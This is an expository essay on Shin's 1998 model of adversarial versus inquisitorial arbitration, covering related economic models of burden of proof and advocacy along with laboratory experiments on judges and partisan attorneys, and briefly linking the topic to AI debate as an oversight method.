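# Shin's 1998 model of adversarial and inquisitorial arbitration, and its use as a precedent for AI debate

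## Shin's question and the proof that two opposed parties can beat one investigator

An arbitrator settling a dispute can investigate alone or let the two sides make their cases. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), an article in the RAND Journal of Economics, the economist Hyun Song Shin proved that hearing the sides is strictly better, even when the arbitrator's own information is on average as good as theirs. The advantage arises when neither side proves its case, because an arbitrator who knows which side was likelier to have proof can learn something from that side's failure to produce it. The comparison matters for AI debate, a training or oversight method in which two AI systems argue about a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that a neutral AI investigator would itself need an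 incentive to seek the truth, and creating that incentive is the problem that debate's designers want to solve.

### The two procedures

Shin compares two ideal types of arbitration. In the adversarial procedure, the arbitrator decides based on what two opposed parties choose to present. In the inquisitorial procedure, the arbitrator decides based only on their own investigation. Actual legal systems are less clear-cut. English and American judges mostly leave the gathering of evidence to the parties' lawyers, while French and German judges take an active part in it but also read what the lawyers file.

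The people in dispute are interested parties, meaning that each wants a particular ruling whatever the truth is. Even a plaintiff who knows that the claim is groundless wants to win. Such a plaintiff is restrained by the evidence being verifiable, which means that a party can withhold it but cannot forge it. For example, the owner of a signed contract can keep it hidden, but nobody can produce a contract that the other side never signed.

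The burden of proof determines which side loses when neither has proved its case. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (2026), for example, the economists Claude Fluet and Thomas Lanzi define the plaintiff as bearing the burden if the arbitrator rules against the plaintiff when nobody submits anything. Lawyers usually think of the burden as fixed in advance, often for reasons of fairness, as when a criminal prosecutor has to bear it. Shin treats it as a tool for finding the truth. He attributes the adversarial procedure's superiority to the arbitrator's ability to allocate the burden effectively, and so to "extract the maximal informational content from apparently inconclusive contests".

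### What each side knows and what silence means

In Shin's model, as the economist Federico Vaccari describes it in *Competition in Signaling* (2021), each party has either learnt nothing or seen a noisy signal of the truth. A party with evidence chooses whether to disclose it. Under the adversarial procedure, the arbitrator sees only the evidence the parties disclose. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the arbitrator obtains, with some probability, an informative signal of their own. The choice is therefore between two pieces of biased information and one piece of unbiased information.

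An arbitrator who knew that a silent party had evidence could treat the silence as a confession. A party with middling evidence would show it to avoid being taken for a party with bad evidence. A party with the next worst evidence would then do the same, and so on until only the very worst stayed hidden. Economists call this unravelling. Opposition between the parties also helps. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that an arbitrator can rely on sufficiently opposed parties to bring out everything that matters, provided that the parties are well informed.

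In Shin's model, a party may be ignorant and so have nothing to show. His earlier paper, *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994), studies an arbitrator who sets the compensation that a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify what the two submit but not how much they know, so a party with bad evidence can pretend to have none, and the unravelling argument fails. Shin found a class of equilibria (situations in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone) where the arbitrator still follows a simple rule. The rule relies only on a probability distribution over the possible facts. The parameters of that distribution capture the uncertainty about how precise each party's information is, so the rule changes when the parties' information changes.

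This is the inference from silence, the conclusion a judge draws when a party who might have had evidence shows none. Silence counts much more against a party with better access to the facts, because that party was more likely to have evidence. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Frances Xu and Wing Suen, 2012) gives a formula for this in a model with a single interested party. Suppose the party's claim starts at even odds, the party finds evidence with probability *x*, the evidence points the right way 80% of the time, and the party always hides it when it is unfavourable. After silence, the probability that the claim is true is (1 − 0.8*x*)/(2 − *x*). If the party finds evidence 40% of the time, this probability is 42.5%, slightly below the initial 50%. If the party finds evidence 80% of the time, it is 30%.

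The last part of the set-up, the phrase "on average, as well informed", makes the comparison fair. Without it, the two parties could win simply because they knew more than the arbitrator. In Vaccari's account, every player in Shin's model is equally well informed on average, so if the parties are better informed, the inquisitor is too. One party can still know more than the other in a particular dispute, and a small example shows how much this matters.

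### A two-state version

The following example simplifies Shin's model and uses numbers picked for easy arithmetic. The truth favours one party or the other, the arbitrator wants the ruling to match it, and the parties care only about winning. This setup is close in outline to the one Fluet and Lanzi use, which they call similar to Shin's.

Let the plaintiff be right with probability 1/2. The plaintiff learns the truth and obtains proof of it with probability *a* = 0.8, and the defendant does so with probability *b* = 0.4. Each party shows proof only when it is favourable, which is its best strategy. Favourable proof wins the case. Showing unfavourable proof would lose it, whereas a party that stays quiet may still win if the opponent has nothing to show.

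Out of 100 disputes, the plaintiff is right in 50 and proves it in 40. The defendant is right in the other 50 and proves it in 20. That leaves 40 disputes in which the arbitrator sees no evidence, and the defendant is right in 30 of them. The arbitrator should therefore rule for the defendant when both sides are silent, which puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff, the better-informed side. The arbitrator then errs only in the 10 disputes where the plaintiff is right but doesn't prove it.

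An inquisitor who learns the truth with probability 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4, finds the answer in 60 of 100 disputes and guesses in the other 40. Nothing favours either side in those 40, because an investigation is equally likely to fail whichever side is right. Half of the guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 20%.

Both arbitrators face 40 disputes without proof, but the lack of proof is more informative under the adversarial procedure. An inquisitor's failure to find proof reflects only bad luck in the search. But when two opposed parties are silent, each silence shifts the odds, and the shifts do not cancel if one party was more likely to have proof. The odds that the plaintiff is right start at 1 to 1. The plaintiff's silence multiplies them by 0.2 and the defendant's silence divides them by 0.6, so they end at 1 to 3.

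In general, if *p* is the prior probability that the plaintiff is right, silence occurs with probability *p*(1 − *a*) when the plaintiff is right and (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) when the defendant is. The arbitrator rules for the likelier side and errs with the smaller of the two probabilities:

error = min( *p*(1 − *a*), (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) )

The error of an inquisitor who learns the truth with probability *q* is (1 − *q*) times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. It falls linearly in *q*, so each equal increase in *q* reduces the error by the same amount.

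Under the adversarial formula, better information for the plaintiff reduces error only once the plaintiff is better informed than the defendant. If the defendant has a 40% chance of learning the truth and the prior is 1/2, the error stays at 30% as the plaintiff's chance rises from zero to 40%. Over that range the defendant bears the burden of proof, so a rightful plaintiff wins with or without proof. Above 40% the burden passes to the plaintiff, and the error falls by half a percentage point for each percentage point added to the plaintiff's chance, reaching 10% when that chance is 80%.

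Shin explained his result in much the same terms in two earlier versions of the article, a 1996 working paper and a 1997 discussion paper with the same title. There he attributes the adversarial procedure's superiority to a "non-convexity", meaning that an interested party's information has increasing marginal returns, while the arbitrator's own information under the inquisitorial procedure does not. The 1998 abstract attributes it to the burden of proof instead. In the two-state example, both explanations describe the same thing, because the returns increase at exactly the point where the burden changes sides.

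The kink also explains why variation between disputes helps. The smaller of two straight lines is a concave function, and the average of a concave function over varying cases is never higher than its value at the average case (Jensen's inequality). Suppose that in half of all disputes the plaintiff is better informed, at 0.8 against 0.4, and in the other half the defendant is, by the same margin. Each party then averages 0.6, the same as the inquisitor. If the arbitrator can tell the two kinds of dispute apart, the arbitrator can put the burden on the better-informed party each time, and the error is 10%, compared with 20% if both parties were at 0.6 in every dispute. An inquisitor whose chance of success varied around 0.6 would gain nothing.

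The equality holds on average over many disputes but need not hold in each one. Suppose the plaintiff is right in only 30% of cases, and consider a dispute in which the defendant is informed with probability 0.8 and the plaintiff with probability 0.4. The adversarial arbitrator errs with probability 14%, and an inquisitor informed with probability 0.6 errs with probability 12%. The inquisitor does better here because the prior favours the defendant while silence counts against the defendant, and the two nearly offset each other. In the mirror-image dispute, where the plaintiff is the better informed, the adversarial error is only 6%. The average adversarial error over the two disputes is therefore 10%, which is below the inquisitor's 12%. The example thus supports a claim about the procedure as a whole, and an arbitrator who could choose the procedure for each dispute would sometimes prefer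 to investigate.

### Changing one assumption at a time

In the earlier example with an even prior and parties at 0.8 and 0.4, the adversarial procedure errs in 10% of disputes and the inquisitor in 20%. If the arbitrator tosses a coin whenever both parties are silent, 20 of the 40 silent disputes in every 100 go wrong, so the error rises to 20% and the adversarial advantage disappears. Shin's result therefore depends on the arbitrator drawing the correct inference from silence, which is demanding for people. When Michael Block and Jeffrey Parker tested Shin's hypothesis in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), their decision makers did not follow the inferential process he postulated.

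Placing the burden of proof on the wrong side leads to more errors than tossing a coin when the parties are silent. An arbitrator who rules for the plaintiff after silence, perhaps because the law requires it, errs in all 30 of the silent disputes in which the defendant is right. The hearing is then less reliable than the inquisitor. This slightly weakens the result as a defence of real adversarial courts, which often assign the burden for reasons unrelated to who holds the evidence.

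That calculation holds the parties' chances of finding proof constant, as does Shin's model, which Xu and Suen note takes the informativeness of the parties as given. If searching takes effort, a question central to Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's 1999 model, the burden of proof itself affects which party knows more. In a numerical example by Fluet and Lanzi, the party who bears the burden searches harder and finds the evidence with probability 0.86, against 0.50 for the opponent, so the arbitrator is right to be suspicious when that party is silent. When the prior is close to even, the burden can be justified in this way whichever party bears it.

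The advantage disappears when the parties are equally informed. With both at 0.6, silence does not change the odds, and the adversarial procedure ties with the inquisitor at 20%. This differs from Shin's result, in which the adversarial procedure is strictly better, partly because his result holds "on average" and so allows for variation between disputes. Another reason is that two signals are better than one, other things equal, which Xu and Suen hold partly drives his result. A second signal has no value in the example because the proof is perfect and each party can prove only its own case. If the plaintiff is right, nothing the defendant knows will reach the arbitrator.

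The second signal can have some value when evidence is noisy. Suppose that each party finds evidence with probability 0.6, that this evidence points the right way only 80% of the time, and that the two searches are independent given the truth. With an all-or-nothing ruling, the two procedures still tie, now at an error of 32%. But suppose the arbitrator can choose any award between 0 and 1, as the arbitrator in Shin's 1994 paper chooses a level of compensation, and the loss is the squared distance from the correct award. The inquisitor's expected loss is then 0.196 and the adversarial arbitrator's is about 0.183. The gain comes from disputes in which only one party shows evidence. Because the other party might have had an answer but showed none, that evidence deserves more weight than it would if an inquisitor had found it.

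The choice of inquisitor matters at least as much. An inquisitor who knew everything that either party knows would lack the truth only when neither party had it. If the parties search independently, that happens in 12 disputes out of 100. The inquisitor then has to guess and is wrong half the time, so the error is 6%, compared with 10% for the adversarial procedure. The four-point difference comes from disputes in which the plaintiff is right but has no proof, while the defendant has the proof and withholds it. Shin does not compare the adversarial procedure with this kind of inquisitor. His inquisitor is as well informed as a party on average. That is a natural benchmark if one investigator can do about as much work as one party's lawyer, but it favors the adversarial procedure if the budget for two lawyers could pay for two neutral investigators.

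Shin's model and the example both assume that evidence is verifiable. If parties could freely forge proof, each would present some, and the arbitrator would learn nothing from either. The error rate would then rise to 50%, compared with 20% for an inquisitor working from honest evidence. In a passage that Vaccari quotes, Shin warned that "potential violations of the verifiability assumption will be an important limiting factor".

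Last, the arbitrator in the example knows that the plaintiff is informed with probability 0.8 and the defendant with probability 0.4. Suppose instead that the better-informed side is equally often the plaintiff and the defendant, and that the arbitrator cannot tell which it is. Silence then leaves the odds even, and the arbitrator errs in 20% of disputes wherever the burden lies. An arbitrator who identifies the better-informed side in three disputes out of four errs in 15%. Shin's arbitrator cannot see whether a silent party actually had proof, but very probably does know how likely each party was to have it. The rule in Shin's 1994 paper depends on how precise each party's information is, so the arbitrator must know this to apply it. In 1998 Shin writes of allocating the burden "in an effective manner", which requires some idea of who was likely to have proof.

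## Other economic models that support, limit or reverse the result

Shin's arbitrator has to estimate how likely a silent party was to have proof. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a situation without this difficulty, in which everyone knows that the parties hold the facts. As Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) describe the model in *Sequential Advocacy*, the result depends on how sophisticated the judge is. A sophisticated judge draws conclusions from what a party withholds, which leads to all the facts being disclosed (unravelling), even with only one party. An unsophisticated judge learns only what the parties show. With one party, this judge sees only the facts that favour that party, and adding a second party with opposite interests makes the other facts more likely to come out.

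Competition between the parties can therefore make up for a judge's poor inferences. It does so less reliably in Shin's model, because an uninformed opponent cannot produce a document that the other party is hiding.

### Paying someone to search

Both models take the parties' knowledge as given. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) instead studies how to motivate people to gather the information, and gives a separate argument for using opposed parties.

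In the set-up as Beniers and colleagues restate it, a decision maker chooses among two changes, A and B, and the status quo. In a government budget, for example, A could be an increase in a ministry's spending and B a cut. There is a good case for A with probability *α* and, independently, a good case for B with the same probability. Investigating either one costs *K*, and if a good case exists, the search finds evidence of it with probability *q*. A search therefore succeeds with probability *x* = *αq*. If evidence turns up for only one change, that change is the best decision. If it turns up for both or neither, the decision maker should keep the status quo.

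The decision maker sees the evidence but cannot write a contract that depends on it or on how hard anybody worked. Economists call such evidence unverifiable, which here means only that no court could enforce payment for it; nobody can forge it. The decision maker therefore has to tie pay to the final decision, which everyone can observe.

Suppose each search costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4, and a single investigator is to search for both causes. The investigator receives a prize if the decision is A or B and nothing for the status quo, because paying for the status quo would reward doing nothing. An investigator who searches for one cause wins the prize 40% of the time. One who searches for both wins it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time. The second search adds eight percentage points to the chance of winning, so to be worth making it requires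 a prize of at least 1/0.08, or 12.5. At that prize, the investigator's expected pay is 6, three times the cost of the two searches.

In general the prize has to be *K*/[*x*(1 − 2*x*)], which grows without limit as *x* approaches 1/2. At *x* = 0.45 it is about 22*K*. At 1/2, an investigator wins the prize half the time whether they search once or twice, so no prize can make the second search worthwhile. Above 1/2, the second search reduces the investigator's chance of being paid. This happens because two conflicting pieces of evidence cancel out and leave the investigator no better off than someone who found nothing.

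The decision maker can instead hire two advocates and pay one only for decision A and the other only for decision B. An advocate wins when their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A prize of 1/0.24, about 4.17, is therefore enough to make each advocate search. Each advocate's expected pay is 1, so the total is 2, which exactly covers the cost of the searches. The required prize, *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)], is finite at every *x* below 1. Even when searches succeed 80% of the time, a prize of 6.25 keeps both advocates searching. The advocate for A still loses the prize if evidence for B is found, but finding that evidence is now the other advocate's job.

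This argument supports Shin's in one important respect, because it explains why silence can be informative. With *α* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.8, *x* is again 0.4. If an advocate searches and finds nothing, the probability that the cause is good falls from 50% to about 17%, whereas it stays at 50% if the advocate never searched. A decision maker can therefore count an advocate's lack of evidence against the cause only when the prize was large enough to make the search worthwhile.

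Beniers and colleagues assume that agents cannot conceal evidence. They add that when information is costly, agents look for it only if they want to supply it, so nothing is concealed in equilibrium. This is plausible for an advocate whose search can turn up only favourable evidence, but in Shin's model a party may learn something unfavourable, and then hides it.

A single investigator would also have a strong motive to hide evidence. In the example, both searches succeed 16% of the time, and reporting both results forfeits the whole prize. If the investigator could suppress one result, the second search would become a second chance at the prize, and a prize of 4.17 would be enough to motivate it, less than is needed when evidence can't be hidden. But in the 16% of cases where both searches succeed, the decision maker would wrongly choose A or B over the status quo.

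The whole difficulty may come from tying pay to the decision. If a contract could instead pay 2.5 for each piece of evidence, one investigator would carry out both searches for an expected total of 2, and the advocates would have no advantage. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends the theory to contracts that depend on the information provided and concludes that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially under advocacy. The economist Palumbo considers another solution, in which the decision maker has little discretion and an unbiased agent does the searching. The agent reports truthfully, but the procedure is rigid, and whether it beats advocacy depends on how likely a search is to find anything.

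Beniers and colleagues' own model covers a further problem, caused by timing. The advocates have two periods to search. If the advocate for A finds evidence in the first period, the advocate for B can no longer obtain B and can at best restore the status quo. To keep that advocate searching, the decision maker has to pay for the status quo as well, which sometimes means paying advocates who found nothing. With the numbers above, the decision maker must pay each advocate 7.5 if the status quo is kept and 15 if the advocate's own cause wins, and each advocate earns 5.9 more than the expected cost of searching.

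Letting the advocates search in turn removes this surplus. The advocate for A goes first, for a prize of 4.17. The advocate for B then knows what A's advocate found, and the decision maker can offer 2.5 for restoring the status quo if A's advocate found evidence, or 2.5 for obtaining B if not. The process is slower or less thorough, because each cause gets one period of searching unless the decision maker allows more time. Beniers and colleagues see this order in European budgeting, where spending ministries argue for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

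In these models the decision maker pays for both searches, but in a criminal trial the defendant may have to pay for their own. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost. They add that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all spending on investigation, while under the adversarial procedure individual wealth limits that spending.

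### Models in which the inquisitor can win

Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, combines the incentive to search and the inference from silence in a model of a binary decision. Both favour the adversarial system. Advocates put more effort into acquiring information than a judge who investigates alone, and the judge gets extra information from their silence when they disclose nothing. But the adversarial judge depends on the advocates to pass on what they know. Where this communication problem is serious enough, the inquisitorial system is more accurate despite its weaker incentives. The two-state example in the previous section has this kind of loss because the defendant sometimes holds proof that the plaintiff is right and never shows it.

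A judge may also have trouble using the evidence presented. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat each procedure as a way of estimating an unknown quantity from costly evidence. Their adversarial court bases its estimate on the most favourable piece of evidence that each party produces, and their inquisitorial court averages a sample. They find that neither procedure is better in every case.

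A simple statistical example shows how this can happen. Suppose one estimate is the average of ten pieces of evidence and another is the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. If the evidence is spread evenly over a fixed range, the highest and lowest pieces tend to fall near the ends of that range, and the midpoint's mean squared error is less than half that of the average. If the evidence follows a bell curve, the extremes vary much more from sample to sample, and the midpoint's error is nearly twice that of the average. The better court can therefore depend on how the evidence is distributed, even ignoring the cost of collecting it.

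Cost is central to Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (2011). They use "inquisitorial" for a procedure in which the judge decides whether to hear testimony from neither party, one or both. The judge does not investigate, so their comparison differs from Shin's. They justify this usage by pointing out that even in so-called inquisitorial systems, it is essentially the parties who present the evidence in civil cases.

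In the simpler version of their model, both parties know the correct damages, and either can reveal them at a fixed cost. Under the adversarial procedure, a party does so only if the correct figure differs from the expected one by enough to repay that cost. If both stay silent, the judge can therefore infer that the expected figure is roughly right. The silence favours neither party, because the judge knows that both are informed and their costs are equal.

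An inquisitorial judge has to decide whether to order testimony before knowing whether the case is unusual. Suppose the total loss is the cost of testimony plus the squared error of the award times a weight for the importance of accuracy, and that the cost of testifying and the standard deviation of damages are both 1. The expected loss under the inquisitorial procedure is 1 if the judge orders one party to testify, and equals the weight if the judge hears nobody. Under the adversarial procedure, it is about 0.32 plus 0.20 times the weight. The adversarial procedure is therefore better when the weight is between about 0.4 and 3.4. Below that range it is better to forbid testimony, and above it, to require it. At a weight of 1, the parties testify in exactly the disputes where testimony is worth its cost, and the adversarial loss is about half the inquisitorial one.

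Emons and Fluet then relax Shin's assumption that nobody can forge evidence. They let the parties distort their testimony, at a cost that rises with the size of the distortion. The judge knows how much each party will exaggerate, corrects for it and reaches the right figure whenever somebody testifies, so the harm is the money spent on exaggeration. An inquisitorial judge can reduce this spending by ordering both parties to testify, because each then has less influence on the award and exaggerates half as much as a party ordered to testify alone. The inquisitorial procedure is better, however much accuracy matters, when the parties would spend heavily on distortion, the fixed cost of testifying is low and the damages are very uncertain beforehand.

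Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, assume that no evidence is hidden. The parties compete by proposing interpretations of facts everyone has seen, which the model represents as probability distributions that could have produced the evidence. The court awards the damages implied by the interpretation it finds more likely. If the court can rank the two without error, both parties propose the best-supported interpretation, since the opponent could beat any exaggeration with something slightly more credible. If the court makes mistakes, an exaggerated claim sometimes wins, so each party exaggerates somewhat, accepting a lower chance of winning in return for a better award if it does.

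In Froeb and colleagues' numerical example, the evidence consists of two observations, 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best-supported award is 0.349. The plaintiff argues for 0.507 and the defendant for 0.253. The plaintiff wins 43% of the time, so the average award is 0.362. This average is biased towards the plaintiff, whose claim is less likely and more extreme than the defendant's. The plaintiff also proposes a distribution with a wider spread, in effect arguing that the evidence doesn't show much either way. Froeb and colleagues compare this to the obfuscation common in litigation and political campaigns.

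The average bias here is small, but each ruling is far from accurate because the court has to pick one of two slanted figures. Both problems shrink as the court gets better at judging credibility or as evidence accumulates. The comparison somewhat favors the inquisitor, which Froeb and colleagues model as a court that finds the best interpretation without error. Still, the model identifies a limit on Shin's result. When all the evidence has already been disclosed, the court can infer nothing from a party's silence, and the adversarial procedure loses the advantage he described.

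### Cross-examination

Fluet and Lanzi add cross-examination to their model and find that on its own it makes rulings worse, even though questioning parties seems a natural remedy if they hide evidence. This contrasts with the view of the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth".

In their numerical example, the evidence is equally likely to consist of one document or two. The first document favours the correct side 70% of the time, and the second, if it exists, is conclusive. The plaintiff bears the burden of proof. A plaintiff who shows only a favourable first document may be hiding an unfavourable second one. The defendant's silence makes this less likely, because a defendant who had found the second document would have produced it. How much less likely depends on how hard the defendant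 searched.

Cross-examination is an imperfect test of whether the plaintiff is hiding something. The defendant's lawyer designs the test and wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible, whether or not anything is hidden. The only limit is that a failure must still persuade the arbitrator to rule against the plaintiff. The lawyer does best at that limit, where a failed test leaves the arbitrator at even odds. In the example, 44% of honest plaintiffs and 85% of those hiding the second document fail.

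In 1,000 disputes where the plaintiff has found the evidence, 250 plaintiffs honestly present a single favourable document, and about 52 present one while hiding a second that the defendant has not found. Some 154 of these plaintiffs fail the test, 110 honest and 44 not. Since the first document is sometimes misleading, the plaintiff should win only 77 of the 154 disputes. Without cross-examination, the arbitrator would have ruled for the plaintiff in all 154 and been wrong in 77. With it, the arbitrator rules for the defendant in all 154 and is also wrong in 77, so the same number of errors now harm the plaintiff instead of the defendant.

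The share of correct rulings drops from 76.8% to 73.7% because both sides search less. The defendant can now attack the plaintiff's evidence without finding any of its own, and its chance of finding evidence falls from 50% to 31%. The plaintiff gains less from finding evidence, so its chance falls from 86% to 79%. Because the defendant searches less, its silence is also a weaker sign that the plaintiff is honest. Hidden documents go unanswered in 52 of the 1,000 disputes, up from 37.

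Re-examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks further questions, solves much of this problem. That lawyer can distinguish doubtful failures from convincing ones and win back the arbitrator in the doubtful cases. A cross-examiner who expects this gains nothing from a test that many honest plaintiffs fail, and so chooses a more selective one. Only 5% of honest plaintiffs now fail, against 55% of those hiding something. In 1,000 disputes of the same kind, about 36 plaintiffs fail, and the defendant is in the right in about 28 of those cases. The arbitrator learns as much as they would from neutral questioning with the same questions available.

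The share of correct rulings rises to 77.4%, slightly above the 76.8% with no questioning. This gain is not guaranteed, because the prospect of questioning still discourages the plaintiff from searching. Fluet and Lanzi also try a second range of possible questions, whose answers more often suggest concealment. With these questions, the share of correct rulings is 76.0% with re-examination and 71.7% without it, both lower than with no questioning. They conclude that a tribunal should either allow no examination or combine cross-examination with re-examination or a substitute, such as questions from the court.

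## Laboratory tests with human judges

Shin's arbitrator draws the right conclusion when neither side shows any proof. Block and Parker examined whether people do the same in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004), which followed their 2000 working paper. They studied laboratory disputes in which the decisive fact never came out. If Shin is right, adversarial judges should decide such disputes more accurately than inquisitorial judges when one party is better informed than the other.

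The participants who played judges did not reason as Shin's model requires, and inquisitorial judges were more accurate than adversarial ones. Adversarial judges were also more inclined to divide the stake equally, which fits Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that advocacy favours intermediate outcomes.

These findings bear on why the adversarial arbitrator does better in Shin's model. In the two-state example, the advantage comes only from ruling for the defendant in the 40 disputes out of 100 without evidence, which gives the stake to the wrong party 10 times. An arbitrator who splits the stake in those 40 disputes gives the wrong party half of it each time, for a total of 20 full stakes, as many as a coin toss or the inquisitor would misplace.

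Splitting the stake can be sensible if large errors matter more than small ones. But when the loss is the square of the error and the odds are 3 to 1 for the defendant, the plaintiff should get a quarter of the stake. An equal split is best only at even odds, so an arbitrator who always splits equally is ruling as if silence carried no information. Some subjects may simply have thought an equal split fair.

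Shin's inquisitor investigates independently of the parties, whereas the inquisitor in these experiments had the parties as witnesses, and they still wanted to win. A judge in that position may learn something from an evasive answer, which could be one reason the inquisitorial judges did better. Selection is also a problem, because if one procedure uncovers more of the hidden facts, the disputes left unresolved under the two procedures may differ in difficulty.

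Block and Parker think formal burdens of proof matter because they supply a default rule, which their experiment withheld from the judges. A judge told to rule against the plaintiff whenever there is no proof does not have to infer anything, because whoever wrote the rule has already worked out which side usually has better access to the facts. This is feasible for a class of similar disputes, such as claims over records that one side always keeps. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against Shin's description of how arbitrators reason than against a court that follows a well-chosen rule. It does not show whether adversarial judges with such a rule would have outperformed the inquisitorial ones.

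### Whether the opponent has a clue

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) analysed together a multiyear series of experiments on disputes with hidden facts. They measured how often those facts came out and how accurate the decisions were. In the adversarial version, two opposed parties controlled the development and presentation of the facts, and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the fact-finding and the parties served only as witnesses.

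Which procedure worked better depended on what the party who deserved to win knew about the other side's secret. In the condition Block and colleagues call private information, the party who deserved to lose held discrediting information and the opponent knew nothing about it. The inquisitorial procedure then revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. The adversarial procedure did better on both measures under correlated information, where the opponent had a clue to the secret's content.

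Suppose a buyer sues the seller of a used car, and the seller has a mechanic's report describing faulty brakes. If the buyer doesn't know the car was inspected, the information is private. The buyer doesn't know what to ask and a passive referee asks nothing, but a referee who questions the seller about the car's history might find the report. If a neighbour has told the buyer that the car spent a week at a brake specialist's, the information is correlated. The buyer now has a good question and a strong motive to keep asking it.

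This fits Kim's theoretical result that the inquisitorial system can be more accurate when the adversarial judge has trouble getting information out of the parties. It also shows how much an adversarial hearing relies on the opponent. Milgrom and Roberts's argument for competition depends on the parties being well informed, and even a clue makes the buyer better informed.

If car sellers usually have their cars inspected, Shin's arbitrator could rule correctly without seeing the report, by counting the seller's silence against the seller. But this works only because a seller might have had favourable evidence. If the only decisive information is damaging and the party who deserves to lose always holds it, both sides stay silent whoever is in the wrong, and even a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from that silence. The private-information disputes seem close to this pattern, so Block and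 Parker's judges may have been able to infer less from silence than Shin's arbitrator can.

### How advocates search for evidence

Dewatripont and Tirole argue for advocates because advocates are willing to search for information. Lind, Thibaut and Walker had already tested a similar claim by lawyers that partisan attorneys uncover more facts than neutral ones, in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973). They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a criminal case about a man who stabbed a friend during a fight and pleaded self-defence.

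The students had five chances to buy facts about the case with points they had an incentive to save. Each fact cost more than the last, just as evidence becomes harder to find once a lawyer has collected what is easily available. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half of the students were "client-centered", meaning that they represented one of the men and their pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were "court-centered", with instructions to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Lind and colleagues also varied what each student believed about the opposing attorney's role, and whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts the student bought were favourable.

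Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the evidence was going against them. With 25% of the facts favourable, they bought an average of about 26 facts, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. With balanced or favourable evidence, the difference was not statistically significant, although partisans with favourable evidence bought somewhat fewer facts than neutral students. When the evidence was uneven, two opposed partisans together bought about 44 facts and two neutral attorneys about 42. Opposition therefore had little effect on total searching, but it shifted effort towards the side with the weaker case. The judge did not receive more information either, as pairs of attorneys passed on an average of between 18 and 20 different facts under every arrangement, with no reliable difference.

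The two kinds of attorney differed much more in what they passed on. Lind and colleagues built an index that is 0 when the mix of facts an attorney presents matches the mix the attorney found, and 1 when the presentation is as slanted as possible. Neutral students scored between 0.01 and 0.15, and partisans between 0.81 and 0.97. Partisans hid most of the unfavourable evidence, as Shin assumes, but not all of it. They showed more of it when they faced another partisan, and Lind and colleagues suggest that these students were so keen to win that they mistook some unfavourable facts for favourable ones.

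Two neutral attorneys gave the judge an almost exact picture of the evidence they had found. Two opposing partisans also did so when the evidence was balanced, because their omissions cancelled out. But when the evidence they found was split 25–75, they presented it as about 36–64, which made the weaker case look stronger than it was.

The students' purchases account for nearly all of this shift. On average, the partisan with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, of which a quarter (about 7) were favourable. The partisan with the stronger case bought 17, of which three-quarters (about 13) were favourable. If each had shown only favourable facts, the weaker side would have supplied 35% of the evidence. If they had bought equal numbers, its share would have been 25%, and selective presentation would have done no harm.

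A partisan facing a neutral attorney distorted balanced evidence, turning an even split into 60–40 in the partisan's favour. Lind and colleagues compare this arrangement to German criminal courts, where the defence lawyer is partisan but the prosecutor is less so. They see some value in the tilt that two partisans produce, because the first facts found may be unrepresentative by chance, and the losing side can correct for this by searching further. Their experiment could not show such a correction because they fixed the share of favourable facts in advance, so a student who kept buying facts would keep finding the same mix.

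The study also has no judge reaching a verdict, so it can't show whether the tilt would cause errors. A judge who knew how hard each side had searched could allow for the tilt. But the students' effort depended on how their early purchases turned out, which a judge would not normally see, and this makes the inference in Shin's model harder to draw. The neutral arrangement does not correspond to Shin's inquisitor either, because it consists of two attorneys who investigate on the court's behalf.

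### Experts who disagree

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, studied judges who hear two opposed experts and cannot tell which one is honest. The 324 participants, all enrolled in undergraduate classes, answered maths problems from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. A correct answer earned 50 cents, a wrong one cost 50 cents, and a blank left earnings unchanged.

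A control group worked alone. For everyone else, the experimenter picked two participants before each problem to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every participant who answered correctly, and the other 50 cents for every participant who answered wrongly. Each expert then recommended an answer and could lie. The participants knew that the experts' interests were opposed but not which expert was paid for correct answers.

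Economists call statements like these cheap talk, because lying carries no penalty. In theory, listeners will ignore them. If the experts disagree, listeners do not know whom to believe, and if the experts agree, both could be lying. Boudreau and McCubbins therefore expected the participants to do no better than the control group.

On average, the prediction was nearly right. Hearing the experts raised the chance of a correct answer by 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that just included zero, and did not significantly raise earnings. The gain came from problems on which both experts told the truth, where the chance of a correct answer rose by 37 points. Participants apparently assumed that two experts who agreed must be right, which worked because both experts lied on only two occasions. On the other problems, where the experts nearly always contradicted each other, participants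 did not do significantly better than the control group.

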